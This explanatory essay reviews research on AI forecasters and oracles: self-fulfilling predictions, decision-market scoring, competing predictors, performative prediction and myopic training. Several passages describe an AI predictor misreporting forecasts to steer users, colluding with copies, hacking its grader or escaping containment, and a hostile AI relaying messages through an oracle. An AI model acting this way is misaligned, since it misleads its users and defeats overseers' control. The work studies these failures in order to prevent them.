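Suppose two sites forecast the same campaign, and backers respond to whichever forecast they can see. If one site's forecast is *q*, the other's best report is 0.3 + 0.5*q*, and the two sites settle at 0.6 if both follow this rule. If each site independently erases one answer in ten, the best report becomes 0.9(0.3 + 0.5*q*) + 0.1 × 0.5, and they settle at about 0.58. The erasures have almost no effect because backers nearly always see at least one of the two forecasts.

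If both sites used the same random draw, they would erase their answers together and both would report 0.5. Two cooperating companies could share a draw, but it is hard to imagine every forecaster in a financial market sharing one, since many would keep their systems secret.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also considers an oracle that answers as if it did not exist. People in that imagined world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, which would raise the same problem. The oracle could instead answer as if no oracles were possible, but such a world might be too different from ours to be informative, and nobody knows how to train for it because there are no real examples from it. A more modest proposal replaces the oracle in the imagined world with a simple forecaster that has fixed probabilities. This removes the loop, although somebody has to choose the forecaster.

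### Other routes of influence

People can work out an erased answer from the answers they do read. If the site hides its forecast for one campaign but publishes forecasts for nine others and the expected number of successes among all ten, anyone can find the hidden forecast by subtraction.

Commenters on *Contest* pointed out that an accurate oracle could pass on a message from a hostile AI. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the most useful message they would write a week from now if its answer stayed hidden. If a hostile AI would take over during that week, the hostile AI would write the message. The oracle would then deliver it to people who still had time to prevent the takeover, and the message might persuade them to help the hostile AI instead. If each week's message could draw on a later oracle's answer, the hostile AI could be decades away.

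The commenters' fix for long chains is to stop using oracles after any erasure for as long as the forecast covers. A hostile AI that arose within that period could still interfere, though one commenter pointed out that it might not bother, because it would have to spend effort in its own world to benefit an AI in a world where the erasure never happened. Dai's list of problems that erasure leaves unsolved includes a hostile agent controlling the training data and simulators tampering with the training signal. He thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe.

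An oracle might also treat its own answer as evidence about other oracles. If it writes a message that would persuade people to release it, similar oracles have probably already written such messages, and one of them may be about to free it. An oracle that considers only the effects of its answer would ignore this possibility, because its answer would not cause the other oracle to free it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* acknowledges that its diagrams assume this causal reasoning, so its safety argument does not cover oracles that reason differently.

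Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in reply to Dai. A physical machine computes the loss, and the oracle's answer can affect that machine even if nobody reads it. Making the machine hard to hack brings back the problem of containing a hostile system, since the oracle would still be searching for ways to do harm.

Dai first replied that the machine could be very simple. It would only store the answer in memory and measure how far it was from a correct answer obtained independently, which would leave much less to attack than a human reader does. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, does not optimise for hacking the grader. If a trained system tried to hack it anyway, that would be a failure of inner alignment.

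This persuaded Dai that the aim was to build a system that minimises the true distance between its answer and the correct one, whatever number the machine records. He then noticed that such a system could also reduce that distance by breaking out and changing the correct answer. Developers would need a system that acts as if it could not influence the correct answer, even when it can. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and concluded that the inner alignment problem was harder than he had thought.

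## When the forecast is used to choose between options

A counterfactual oracle describes a future in which nobody has read its answer, but people often consult a predictor because they are about to act. They want to know what will happen if they do A, and what will happen if they do B. The answers are *conditional forecasts*, and they remove one way a predictor can influence the outcome. An unconditional forecast can change the outcome by changing what its readers do, but a forecast of what follows from A already assumes that the reader does A, so its wording can't affect whether it comes true.

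*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be correct for these patients, because they don't get the care if the forecast is 70% or lower, which makes their risk 90%, and they do get it if the forecast is higher, which makes their risk 20%. Reporting exactly 70% minimizes the expected Brier loss, but the patients then go without the care and the forecast is 20 points too low. A pair of conditional forecasts, 90% without the care and 20% with it, is correct, and the doctors can use it to decide what to do.

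However, the hospital will test only one of the two forecasts. If the predictor is honest, patients get the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it reports 90% without the care and 95% with it, the doctors withhold the care and the expected loss is 0.09. Nobody discovers that the 95% forecast is false, because no patient of this type receives the care.

### A lie about the option not taken

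Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.05, and the user takes whichever has the higher forecast. The predictor is scored only on the option taken.

| Report for A | Report for B | Option taken | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | A | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.05 | B | 0.0475 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | B | 0.77 |

The predictor gets its lowest loss by reporting 0 for A, which leads the user to choose B. This cuts the predictor's loss by more than three quarters, but it also cuts the user's chance of success from 70% to 5%. Overstating B's chances would also lead the user to choose B, but the user would then test the false forecast. Understating A's chances doesn't carry this risk because the user never tries A.

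The predictor's record would look excellent. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would give each chosen option a 5% chance of success, and about 50 would succeed. The user could not tell from these results that A was better.

As with self-fulfilling forecasts, the Brier score favours chances far from one half. This does not conflict with choosing the best option if that option is also the most predictable, as when A has a 95% chance of success and B has a 50% chance. A conflict can arise when the best option is uncertain, because a nearly certain failure is as easy to predict as a nearly certain success.

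The logarithmic score also favors lying here, with an expected loss of 0.611 for an honest forecast and 0.199 for the lie. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule guarantees that a user who always picks the option that looks best in the forecasts will get the best one. A symmetric rule treats all options and outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to decide which outcomes are good.

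### Choosing at random some of the time

Economists studied this problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes them as a set of prediction markets, one for each option, combined with a rule that uses the resulting forecasts to pick an option. The organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the chances are 70% and 80% can profit only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the expert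 collects the profit, and the organiser cancels the misleading bet on B.

Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being taken and to divide the score by that chance. Let *d* be the probability that the user takes A, and let *L*(A) and *L*(B) be the expected losses of the two forecasts. The predictor's expected loss is then

*d* × *L*(A)/*d* + (1 − *d*) × *L*(B)/(1 − *d*) = *L*(A) + *L*(B).

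Steering changes *d*, which no longer affects the total. In the two-option example, honest forecasts give a total of 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575, while reporting 0 for A raises it to 0.7475.

This method requires the user to sometimes take an option that looks worse. If that happens one time in twenty, the chance of success falls from 0.7 to about 0.67. The user could reduce the frequency to one in 10,000, but the score on those rare occasions would be multiplied by 10,000. An honest predictor would then have a loss of 9,025 if the user tried B and it succeeded. Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. As with rare erasures, developers would also get very few training examples, in this case of the less promising option.

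Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action if a random draw selects it, and may not know the exact probabilities that the scoring requires. If a predictor predicts that the user will back out, it can again give a false forecast for that option.

Chen and colleagues also prove that their markets need this randomness. If two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance of being taken, any given report has the same expected score for both, so no scoring rule can give each a strict incentive to report their own belief.

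Two papers get around the proof by changing the setting. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. Each is therefore unsure which option will win, and under certain technical conditions this uncertainty can replace the random draw. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) builds on peer prediction, which uses other forecasters' reports in place of a result that nobody can observe. This helps only if those forecasters are reasonably accurate.

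### Giving the adviser a share in the outcome

The user could instead reward the predictor for the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and forecasts what will happen if the user takes it. They show that the workable payment schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the user's project.

Suppose success is worth 1 to the user and failure 0, and a share pays the same amounts. An expert who holds one share expects 0.7 from A and 0.05 from B, so recommends A. To learn the probability as well, the user can sell shares at a rising price, so that an expert who already has *x* shares pays *x* per share for the next small fraction. An expert who recommends A keeps buying until the price reaches 0.7. The 0.7 shares cost 0.245 and have an expected payout of 0.49, for an expected profit of 0.245. Recommending B would bring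 an expected profit of only about 0.001. The expert therefore recommends A, and the user can tell A's chance of success from the number of shares bought.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring scheme that rewards an expert for recommending the best option can elicit only that option and its expected value. For a medical treatment, the expert would have a reason to report the average benefit accurately but would gain nothing by accurately reporting the chance of a rare fatal reaction. Any reward for getting such details right would draw the expert towards treatments whose results are easy to predict. When there are several experts, the scheme must not let any of them hold a bet that pays off if the chosen option fails.

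Shares seem a poor fit for an AI predictor. They reward the system for bringing about outcomes that the user values, which is the kind of objective that people hoped to avoid by building an oracle. Hudson adds that it is hard to specify what the user values. The user could rate the outcome after it happens, but the system would then benefit from anything that raised the rating, including changes to the user's values or ability to report them.

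### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the ordinary score for accuracy but adds a second predictor. Each predictor's final score is its own score on the option taken, minus its rival's score on the same option. With *n* predictors, the score of predictor *i* is

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ, *q*) − (average of *s*(*p*ⱼ, *q*) over the other predictors),

where *s* is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, *p*ᵢ is the predictor's forecast for the option taken, and *q* is the true distribution of outcomes. The scores always add up to zero.

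A predictor cannot change its rival's forecast, so for any given option it still does best by reporting the truth. But it no longer gains from steering the user to an option whose outcome is easier to predict. If both predictors are honest, each has a Brier loss of 0.21 when the user takes A and 0.0475 when the user takes B, so the difference between them is 0 either way. For the same reason, they gain nothing by making the outcome harder to predict.

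The cancellation makes steering pointless, but it would not by itself stop both predictors from reporting 0 for A. Hudson therefore also requires the user to judge each option only by its most favourable forecast and choose the option that scores best. Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this rule "optimistic".

Suppose both predictors report 0 for A and 0.05 for B. If one of them switches to the honest 0.7 for A, the user takes A. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.21, which is 0.49 lower than the other's 0.7. A predictor also gains by abandoning a shared exaggeration. If both report 0.9 for B, one can switch to the honest 0.05 without changing the user's choice, because the user still acts on the other's 0.9. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.7225 lower than the other's.

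Hudson's main theorem applies this reasoning to any number of options and outcomes. It assumes two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities, and a user who follows the optimistic rule. An *equilibrium* is a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the user takes the option they would have chosen had they known the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that option. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't apply here because it concerned a single predictor.

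The theorem guarantees less about the other options. Predictors have no reason to lie about them, but no strict reason to be honest either. Large lies are still risky when an option is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance and B has a 0.6 chance. If one predictor reports 0 for B, its rival can report 0.71, which gets B taken and leaves the rival much closer to the truth. By this argument, reports for B must be between 0.5 and 0.7. If B's true chance were only 0.05, reporting 0 would be safe, because the rival would have to exaggerate far more to get B taken.

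A user who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the forecasts instead. With two predictors, this also works if the user's preferences meet a mild consistency condition, which expected-utility preferences do. With three predictors, averaging can fail. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of success and B has a 0.6 chance, but all three predictors report 0 for A and 0.6 for B. If one predictor switched to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 0.33 for A and 0.4 for B, so the user would still choose B. Hudson's 2024 version shows that averaging works again if groups of predictors can change their reports together. Another solution is to pick one predictor at random and take the option it rates best.

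Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this form can achieve the result for every set of user preferences, so developers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

### Honest forecasts for several options

Sometimes people need accurate forecasts for options they don't take. For example, developers might train a system to propose actions and grade each proposal on its predicted outcome because they can only try one. Hudson describes a rule that always takes an option on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. This rule gives the predictors a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly, but if errors make their forecasts differ even slightly, the user may end up with any option, good or bad.

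Random choice is more practical with competing predictors, because the user can randomise over only the options they would accept if they knew the truth, and the predictors will be honest about each of those. Doctors with five treatments could randomise among four and exclude one that is too dangerous. They would learn that the fifth treatment deserved to be excluded, though they might not get an accurate forecast for it. Chen and colleagues' single-score scheme would require them to include all five.

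The proof combines the optimistic rule with three conditions on how the user randomises. Improving an option's forecast must not exclude that option. Worsening an option's forecast must not exclude a different option. If an option stays excluded, changes to its forecast must not affect the other options' chances of being chosen.

### Experiments with a simulated user

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the options, taking those with better forecasts more often. The training program could calculate how each change to a forecast would affect the user's choice, so training directly rewarded steering that choice.

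The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, it competed against a slightly different version produced by *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network. According to Manifund's report on the project, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, using dropout avoids the need to train a second model.

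Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the options the user took. Forecast accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving at about the same time. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all options and the user's results kept improving. Hudson found that steering reinforces itself under ordinary training. Once the forecast for an option is inaccurate, training rewards the model for keeping the user away from that option, which reduces the incentive to correct the forecast.

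The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Hudson tried three treatments: competition with an exact copy, competition with a dropout version, and ordinary training with the reward for steering removed. Competition with the dropout version reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward did, and it gave the user better results. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences between the two kinds of competition were not.

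The exact copy performed much like removing the reward because it gave the model no incentive to influence the user's choice. If the user takes option *a* with probability *d*ₐ, the model's expected score is the sum over all options of *d*ₐ(*s*ₐ − *s*′ₐ), where *s*ₐ is its own score on that option and *s*′ₐ is its copy's. When the two scores are equal, changing *d*ₐ does not change the sum, so training only improves the forecasts, with more weight on the options the user takes more often. Hudson suggests that dropout works better because the two forecasts differ slightly, which gives the more accurate version an incentive to get the user to take a neglected option.

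The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors or limited the user to options of above-median value. They show that the zero-sum objective can remove a reward for steering that the experimenter built in, but not how often real training produces steering. A model with eight options is also much simpler than a system that advises a company.

### When the assumptions fail

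The theorems assume that all predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor has the correct probabilities, 0.7 for A and 0.05 for B, but its poorly informed rival reports 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. A predictor that is honest about the chosen option beats its rival by the square of the rival's error on that option. If the informed predictor is honest about both options, the user takes A and the predictor wins by 0.2² = 0.04. If it reports 0 for A and 0.05 for B, the user takes B and the predictor wins by 0.55² ≈ 0.30. The informed predictor therefore has an incentive to steer the user towards the option its rival predicts least accurately.

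*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) describes a related problem in which a government makes decisions, an opposition recommends alternatives, and the public sees only the results of what the government did. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed. If both commit to their choices at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed side. But when there are two options, no such test can also guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, which tossing a coin would already provide. If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, there are settings in which no scoring test can identify the better-informed side. These results don't contradict Hudson's theorems, because the contestants choose options instead of forecasting their outcomes, but they suggest that competition between unequally informed advisers can reduce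 welfare.

Using two copies of one model largely solves the problem of unequal information, but it makes coordination easier. The two predictors cannot both gain by colluding, since their scores add up to zero, but they also lose nothing, because both score 0 whether they tell the truth about A or both report that it will fail. The lie is unstable only because either predictor could gain 0.49 by telling the truth while the other lied. A copy that expected the other to match its answer would have no such incentive. Two systems that shared some goal beyond their scores could also agree to lie without lowering their scores. The method therefore depends on training having produced predictors that try to maximize their own scores and treat each other's answers as fixed.

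It also matters whether the user actually follows the optimistic rule. Suppose they say they will but in practice trust the more pessimistic forecast, as a cautious person might. If both predictors report 0 for A, one that switches to 0.7 no longer changes the decision and gains nothing, so the lie is an equilibrium. Hudson acknowledges that people may find it hard to follow the rule when predictors disagree, which is one reason for proving that averaging works with two predictors.

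Finally, the options have to be specific. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. The forecasts might still influence what the diner orders, and therefore how the meal turns out. Listing every dish at every restaurant would reduce this influence but create far more options. The diner can repeatedly split the list in half and ask for forecasts of what will happen if they continue with each half, so 1,024 dishes would take ten comparisons. With very capable predictors, one comparison is enough. The diner asks a predictor which dish they will choose, and then has the competing predictors compare that dish with all the others as a group.

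## What the training process selects for

The theorems about self-fulfilling forecasts assume a forecaster that already maximises its score, and Hudson's simulation deliberately rewarded steering during training. But developers usually train a predictor on questions whose answers they already know, then use it to answer new ones. The model's outputs during training can't change the known answers, so training never rewards influence, and it is unclear why the finished model would seek it.

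This objection rests on how training works, not on optimism about what networks learn. If part of a network distorts today's forecasts to make later questions easier, training on stored data leaves those questions unchanged, so the distortion only makes the forecasts less accurate. Training penalises the inaccuracy, nothing offsets the penalty, and each update weakens that part of the network. Developers who keep training on new events can preserve this protection by training on a forecast only if nobody saw it before the event was decided. The counterfactual oracle follows the same rule, and a fixed historical dataset satisfies it automatically.

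The objection seems right about a single round of training on old data. It applies less to later training on outcomes the model has affected, how developers choose among finished models, situations the old data never covered, and planning inside the network.

### Retraining on outcomes that the model has affected

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions change its environment and developers retrain the model on data from the changed environment. Whether this cycle teaches the model to steer its environment depends on how each update assigns credit.

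On the crowdfunding site, a published forecast of *p* gives a campaign a 0.3 + 0.5*p* chance of success. Suppose the site publishes 0.6 for half of its campaigns and 0.7 for the other half, so that 60% and 65% of them succeed. Supervised learning uses each result as the target for the forecast, so it leaves the 0.6 forecast unchanged and moves the 0.7 forecast down towards 0.65. Repeated retraining therefore settles at the fixed point of 0.6, where the forecast equals the success rate it produces.

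Reinforcement learning tries out answers and makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The average Brier loss was 0.24 for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.23 for forecasts of 0.7, so training shifts the forecasts towards 0.7 and, after enough rounds, towards 1. The reward included the effects of the forecasts' influence on the outcome, even though the developers never asked for that influence.

A common variant, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), behaves differently. It samples several answers to the same question and rewards each answer for beating the group's average score. Suppose the site samples 0.6 and 0.7 for one campaign and publishes their average, 0.65. The campaign then has a 0.625 chance of success, and the expected loss is 0.235 for the answer of 0.6 and 0.24 for 0.7. The higher answer made the campaign more predictable, but this helped the lower answer just as much,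 so training favours 0.6. The cancellation resembles the one in Hudson's zero-sum scores, although developers adopted GRPO for other reasons. It would disappear if developers published each answer to a separate audience and scored it on a separate outcome.

Some methods reward influence by design. Researchers on performative prediction define a model's *performative risk* as its expected loss on the data that its deployment produces. In the crowdfunding example, this risk is lowest at a forecast of 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms that do well on the data they induce, in some cases by anticipating how the data will shift. A developer might adopt such an algorithm only to cope with people's reactions, but it would also reward the model for causing reactions that lower its loss.

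### Choosing among models

Suppose the site's engineers have two forecasters, both trained only on old data, and try each one on its own set of live campaigns. One publishes 0.6 and the other 0.9. The second has the lower average loss, 0.21 against 0.24, so the engineers keep it. Their choice rewards influence, even though neither model learned from the effects of its own forecasts.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this kind of selection in small experiments. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour, as when a news site's recommendations drive away some readers. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift *present* if the shift would improve the system's score. The incentive is *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it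 even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. They worried that engineers could reveal a hidden incentive without changing the loss.

In *population-based training*, many copies of a model learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% of the copies with duplicates of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Even if each copy learns only from its current loss, this selection also favors copies whose earlier behavior made their present task easier.

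In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is 0. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now in exchange for an easy prediction later. In another test, a model plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

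| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating at the present step, but a model that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained the model on only the present reward, which should have led it to defect.

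Ordinary training almost always gave the intended behaviour in both tests. Models in large populations often failed, and more so when contests were more frequent. They failed even when a contest followed every step, which left no time for a model to benefit from an investment. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation explains this, because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and so tends to collect the better reward.

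The same effect appeared without any contest in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action. Most of the model's defections followed earlier defections and earned a reward of −0.5, while most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0. In three of five runs, the model kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though it was set to give no weight to future rewards.

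The researchers addressed this with *context swapping*, which moves the models among copies of the environment so that each model's investment benefits the next one to arrive. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although models in small populations with a contest at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in their simulated news site, where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised the accuracy of the recommendations faster. It also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster, and changed those interests more in total. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

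Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. The models were also tiny and do not closely resemble any forecaster in use today. The result that carries over best is that a second layer of selection can undo a restriction developers placed on the first.

### What myopia achieves

The models in these tests were supposed to be *myopic*, meaning that they optimize only for the present score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how much protection this gives, using the example of a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so changes his tastes, and it gains 100 points each time after that. A system that adds up rewards over more than two steps will change Bob's tastes, while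 one that considers only the first step will not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also find that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people, so they call it a useful but imperfect control.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces a training method based on myopia. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and the system never receives credit for what actually happens afterwards. The paper proves that, when choosing an action, a system trained this way has a reason to control its current situation and rewards but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a reason to control both.

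In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. A model trained myopically, so that the later consequences of a step did not affect the update for that step, had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. This protection can fail if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes, because the approval then brings later consequences back into the update.

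Myopia cannot remove a forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome of the question it is answering. A crowdfunding forecaster that optimizes for only one campaign still gets its lowest Brier loss by reporting 1, because its forecast affects the outcome within the same episode. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method likewise does not prevent a single action from earning a high reward for the wrong reason.

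### What the historical record leaves open

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein grant the assumption that the oracle is trained on a fixed historical dataset. They argue that because the oracle's answers never affected anything in that dataset, the data contain no evidence about what the oracle should do when its answers do have effects. Several policies with the same training loss would then behave differently in that situation.

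A factual oracle predicts the world in which people read its answer, while a counterfactual oracle predicts the world in which nobody does. For the campaign, an honest factual oracle reports 0.6 and a counterfactual oracle reports 0.5. Records of past campaigns that had no forecast fit both policies equally well.

Oracles also differ in how many answers they take into account. Suppose an oracle's average Brier loss is 0.2 per question. If it minimises its total loss, it gains 20 points when people ask it 100 fewer questions. If it maximises the total of 1 minus the loss, it gains 80 points when they ask 100 more. On a fixed list of questions, the two totals rank policies in the same order, and a myopic oracle, which considers only its current answer, would do equally well. Oracles can also differ in whether they try to be accurate when they answer or to have been accurate once the result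 is known. If an oracle of the second kind later gets a chance to affect the event, it has a reason to make its forecast come true.

Finally, oracles can differ in their decision theory. A *causal* oracle chooses its answer based only on what that answer causes. An *acausal* oracle also takes into account what its answer indicates about the answers of its copies and of its own past and future versions. It might give a slightly worse answer today because similar systems would then probably do the same, which would benefit them all. Myopia does not prevent this. The Q-learning model that cooperated with its past self showed a crude version of this pattern without reasoning about copies.

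Hudson and Treutlein would prefer a *consequence-blind* oracle, one that ignores every connection between its answer and the world when choosing that answer. Such an oracle is automatically myopic and has no incentive to manipulate anyone. They consider it unlikely to arise by default, since blind and aware policies do equally well on old data and an accurate model of the world will normally include the oracle and its readers. To be blind, a factual oracle would need to model that machine without recognising it as itself. Developers could try to hide the oracle's existence from it, but it might infer this from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions, and the missing knowledge could make its forecasts worse. Hudson and Treutlein knew of no way to make blindness more likely, though Bengio and colleagues have since proposed a training design for this purpose.

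They are more hopeful about some of the weaker properties. They think myopia may be the default result of many training procedures, and they hope the same is true of causal reasoning. They also give a reason to expect truthful reports. An oracle that reports its estimate and an oracle that maximises its expected score both have to work out the probability. The second must also calculate which report would score best, but with a proper scoring rule this extra step doesn't improve its score on historical data. If training favours simpler solutions, it should favour the oracle without the extra step.

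This argument seems good, and it makes the point about blindness less important. A truthful oracle could know that it affects its readers and still not exaggerate a campaign's chances. It could also publish the 90% forecast that starts a bank run, since that forecast would be true.

### Whether good predictors become planners

A more alarming view is that very good predictors tend to become *consequentialists*, systems that choose their outputs for their effects. According to this view, training on hard prediction problems favors general problem-solving. Even before it can influence anyone, a capable predictor has to decide which inputs to focus on and which line of thought to continue, and training has shaped these decisions to serve accuracy. When the system becomes able to improve its accuracy by influencing people, doing so would be a natural extension of what it already does.

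The usual reply to the concern that predictive models will seek influence is that developers fit them to data, and a fitted model does not compare answers by their effects. Gradual training would also have to produce imperfect planners before a perfect one, whereas the concern seems to assume a perfect planner from the start. An imperfect planner would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and give a less accurate answer to gain influence, and the next update would remove the machinery that produced that answer. It is also easier for a network never to plan to influence the world than to do so and hide the plan throughout training.

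People who worry that a predictive system will learn to influence its readers argue that training would not reveal this, because a weak system would not yet know how to influence anyone and a strong one would know when to wait. Such a system would have a perfect training record, but so would one that predicted well in training and crashed as soon as people began to use it, which nobody expects. A perfect record is compatible with many strange behaviours, so people who expect this one need to explain why training would produce it. Their best argument is that planning helps with prediction, but that supports planning how to work out an answer much more than planning how the answer will affect readers.

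Maier and colleagues argue that trained systems do not in general satisfy their objectives. This is a reason not to assume that a system will steer just because steering would lower its loss, or that a system trained on harmless data learned only to predict. They point out that far more predictors fit a finite sample than are optimal in the wider world, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Networks' bias toward simple solutions is one factor, and it may also encourage internal models of the world and optimisation procedures that run while the system is in use. Their argument therefore makes internal planning more plausible, but does not show what the plans would be for.

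### Forecasting models trained on real outcomes

In 2025 and 2026, several teams used reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the general method, in which the model produces its reasoning and a forecast, and the program scores them after the event resolves. Most teams used events that were already over. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) say waiting for new events is too slow. They had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles and rewrite any questions that gave away the answer.

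*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the prediction market Polymarket and added news headlines from before each forecast date. The forecasting company Mantic also prepared its research before training (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Thinking Machines). Later systems, such as those in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), search for evidence themselves during training, so the reward also shapes what they look for. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with events that have not happened yet.

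| Team | Training questions | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket, then 100,000 generated ones as well | Brier loss of 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 generated from news | A model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial ones |
| Mantic | About 10,000 | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfection scores 100 |
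| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier loss of 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, at 3,965 event dates | Multi-outcome Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |
| Han and colleagues | 500 a day for eight days, all unresolved | Accuracy and calibration improved in three small models |

The teams used different questions and scales, so the rows are not comparable. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions on which the market was undecided and hid its prices from the models. Their trained model slightly outperformed the commercial ones, but always answering 50% would have beaten them all, with a loss of 0.25. The gains in the other rows are more convincing, although Turtel and colleagues' model still did clearly worse than the market.

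These projects also turned up a case in which training pushes away from honesty although the reward is proper and the forecasts influence nobody. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. If an event has a true chance of 0.8, small differences between forecasts near 0.8 change the Brier loss four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so the costly failures count for too little. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, the update aims at

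(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.2 + 0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.94

instead of 0.8. The distortion shows up in practice. Turtel and colleagues found that standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division.

### Whether a published forecast could return to training

In every row of the table except the last, the events were over before training began, so no forecast made during training could affect the outcome it was scored against. The teams also took care to keep information about the outcomes out of the forecasts. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed text from after the forecast date, and had another language model check what was left. Turtel and colleagues went through their questions only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught the model what had happened.

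A forecaster in public use could still affect later datasets. Mantic enters its systems in public forecasting tournaments, and if people acted on those forecasts, later datasets would include the results alongside other past events. A new model trained on that data would learn to predict outcomes that the old model had helped to shape. But the new model's answers during training would come too late to change those outcomes, so this loop resembles the supervised retraining that led the crowdfunding site to 0.6. It can produce honest self-fulfilling forecasts, but it does not reward exaggeration.

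FutureWorld comes closest to a live training loop. At 20:00 each day, it collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The model searches the web and makes forecasts, which FutureWorld stores. At 20:30 the following day, FutureWorld looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find their answers.

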